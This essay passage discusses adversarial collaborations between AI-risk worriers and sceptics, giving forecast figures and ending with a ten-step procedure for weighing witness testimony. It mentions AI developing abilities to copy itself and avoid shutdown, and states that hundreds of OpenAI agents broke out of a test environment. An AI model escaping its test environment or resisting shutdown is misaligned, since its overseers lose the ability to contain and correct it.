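The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The participants read, talked and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

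| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of very bad effects from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups barely converged, and many participants said their own changes didn't come from the project's arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. But the sceptics said real demonstrations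 would move them more than theory. It would be interesting to ask them again now that hundreds of OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test environment.

The exercise was itself not fully independent, because Open Philanthropy paid for it, and the funder's staff and other effective altruists suggested the worried participants. But a larger tournament in 2022 had much the same result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although the organisers rewarded good arguments.

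Some of that tournament's short-term questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had on average given a 9.7% chance to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, while experts had given 24.6%. Although the experts came closer on those benchmarks, the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. A good record on questions that resolve in three years may therefore be a poor guide to who is right on questions that can't resolve for decades, and whether safety work has done more harm than good may never be settled.

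Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration are mostly positive about it. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) collects responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than usual but better in quality. They rarely abandoned their theories, though they often gained a more detailed view of when each side was right. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody who had given up on a collaboration replied, so this evidence too comes only from those who stayed.

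The method would suit some of the narrower disputes about AI safety. Christiano and Habryka could agree on a base model and a budget for human work, then have one team spend it all on example answers and another spend part of it on RLHF. Ordinary customers, rather than contractors, would rate the results, and a third team would try to provoke both chatbots into embarrassing replies. Habryka has already offered a bet along these lines. In the argument over training programmes, both sides could write down what counts as a safety job before anyone classifies the alumni. Each test would replace one guess with a measurement, though neither would settle whether the movement did net harm.

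### A procedure for reading the next witness

Most useful checks in these cases take a few minutes, and their order matters because the early ones can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Write down how likely you think the claim is, and the weakest points in your own view, before you read the testimony.
2. Split the statement into what happened, what caused it, what would have happened otherwise, and whether that was good or bad. Note which part of the movement the witness means.
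3. Ask which of these the witness could have observed. Give little weight to the rest, however sincere the witness seems.
4. Trace each report to its origin, and count reports with the same origin as one. If you aren't sure whether a witness copied, use a figure in between.
5. Look for a version from before the witness had a stake, and from before anyone knew how things would turn out.
6. Pick out the sentences that cost the witness something with the audience they were written for. Don't let them vouch for the sentences around them.
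7. Read the best reply from someone who was there and wants you to believe the opposite. Keep what both accept, and look for records on what they dispute.
8. Estimate how likely this witness would have been to say the same thing if it were false, and adjust your starting figure by the resulting ratio.
9. Put a witness from the other side through the same steps, especially if you liked the first one's conclusion.
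10. Only then apply your own values to the facts that are left.
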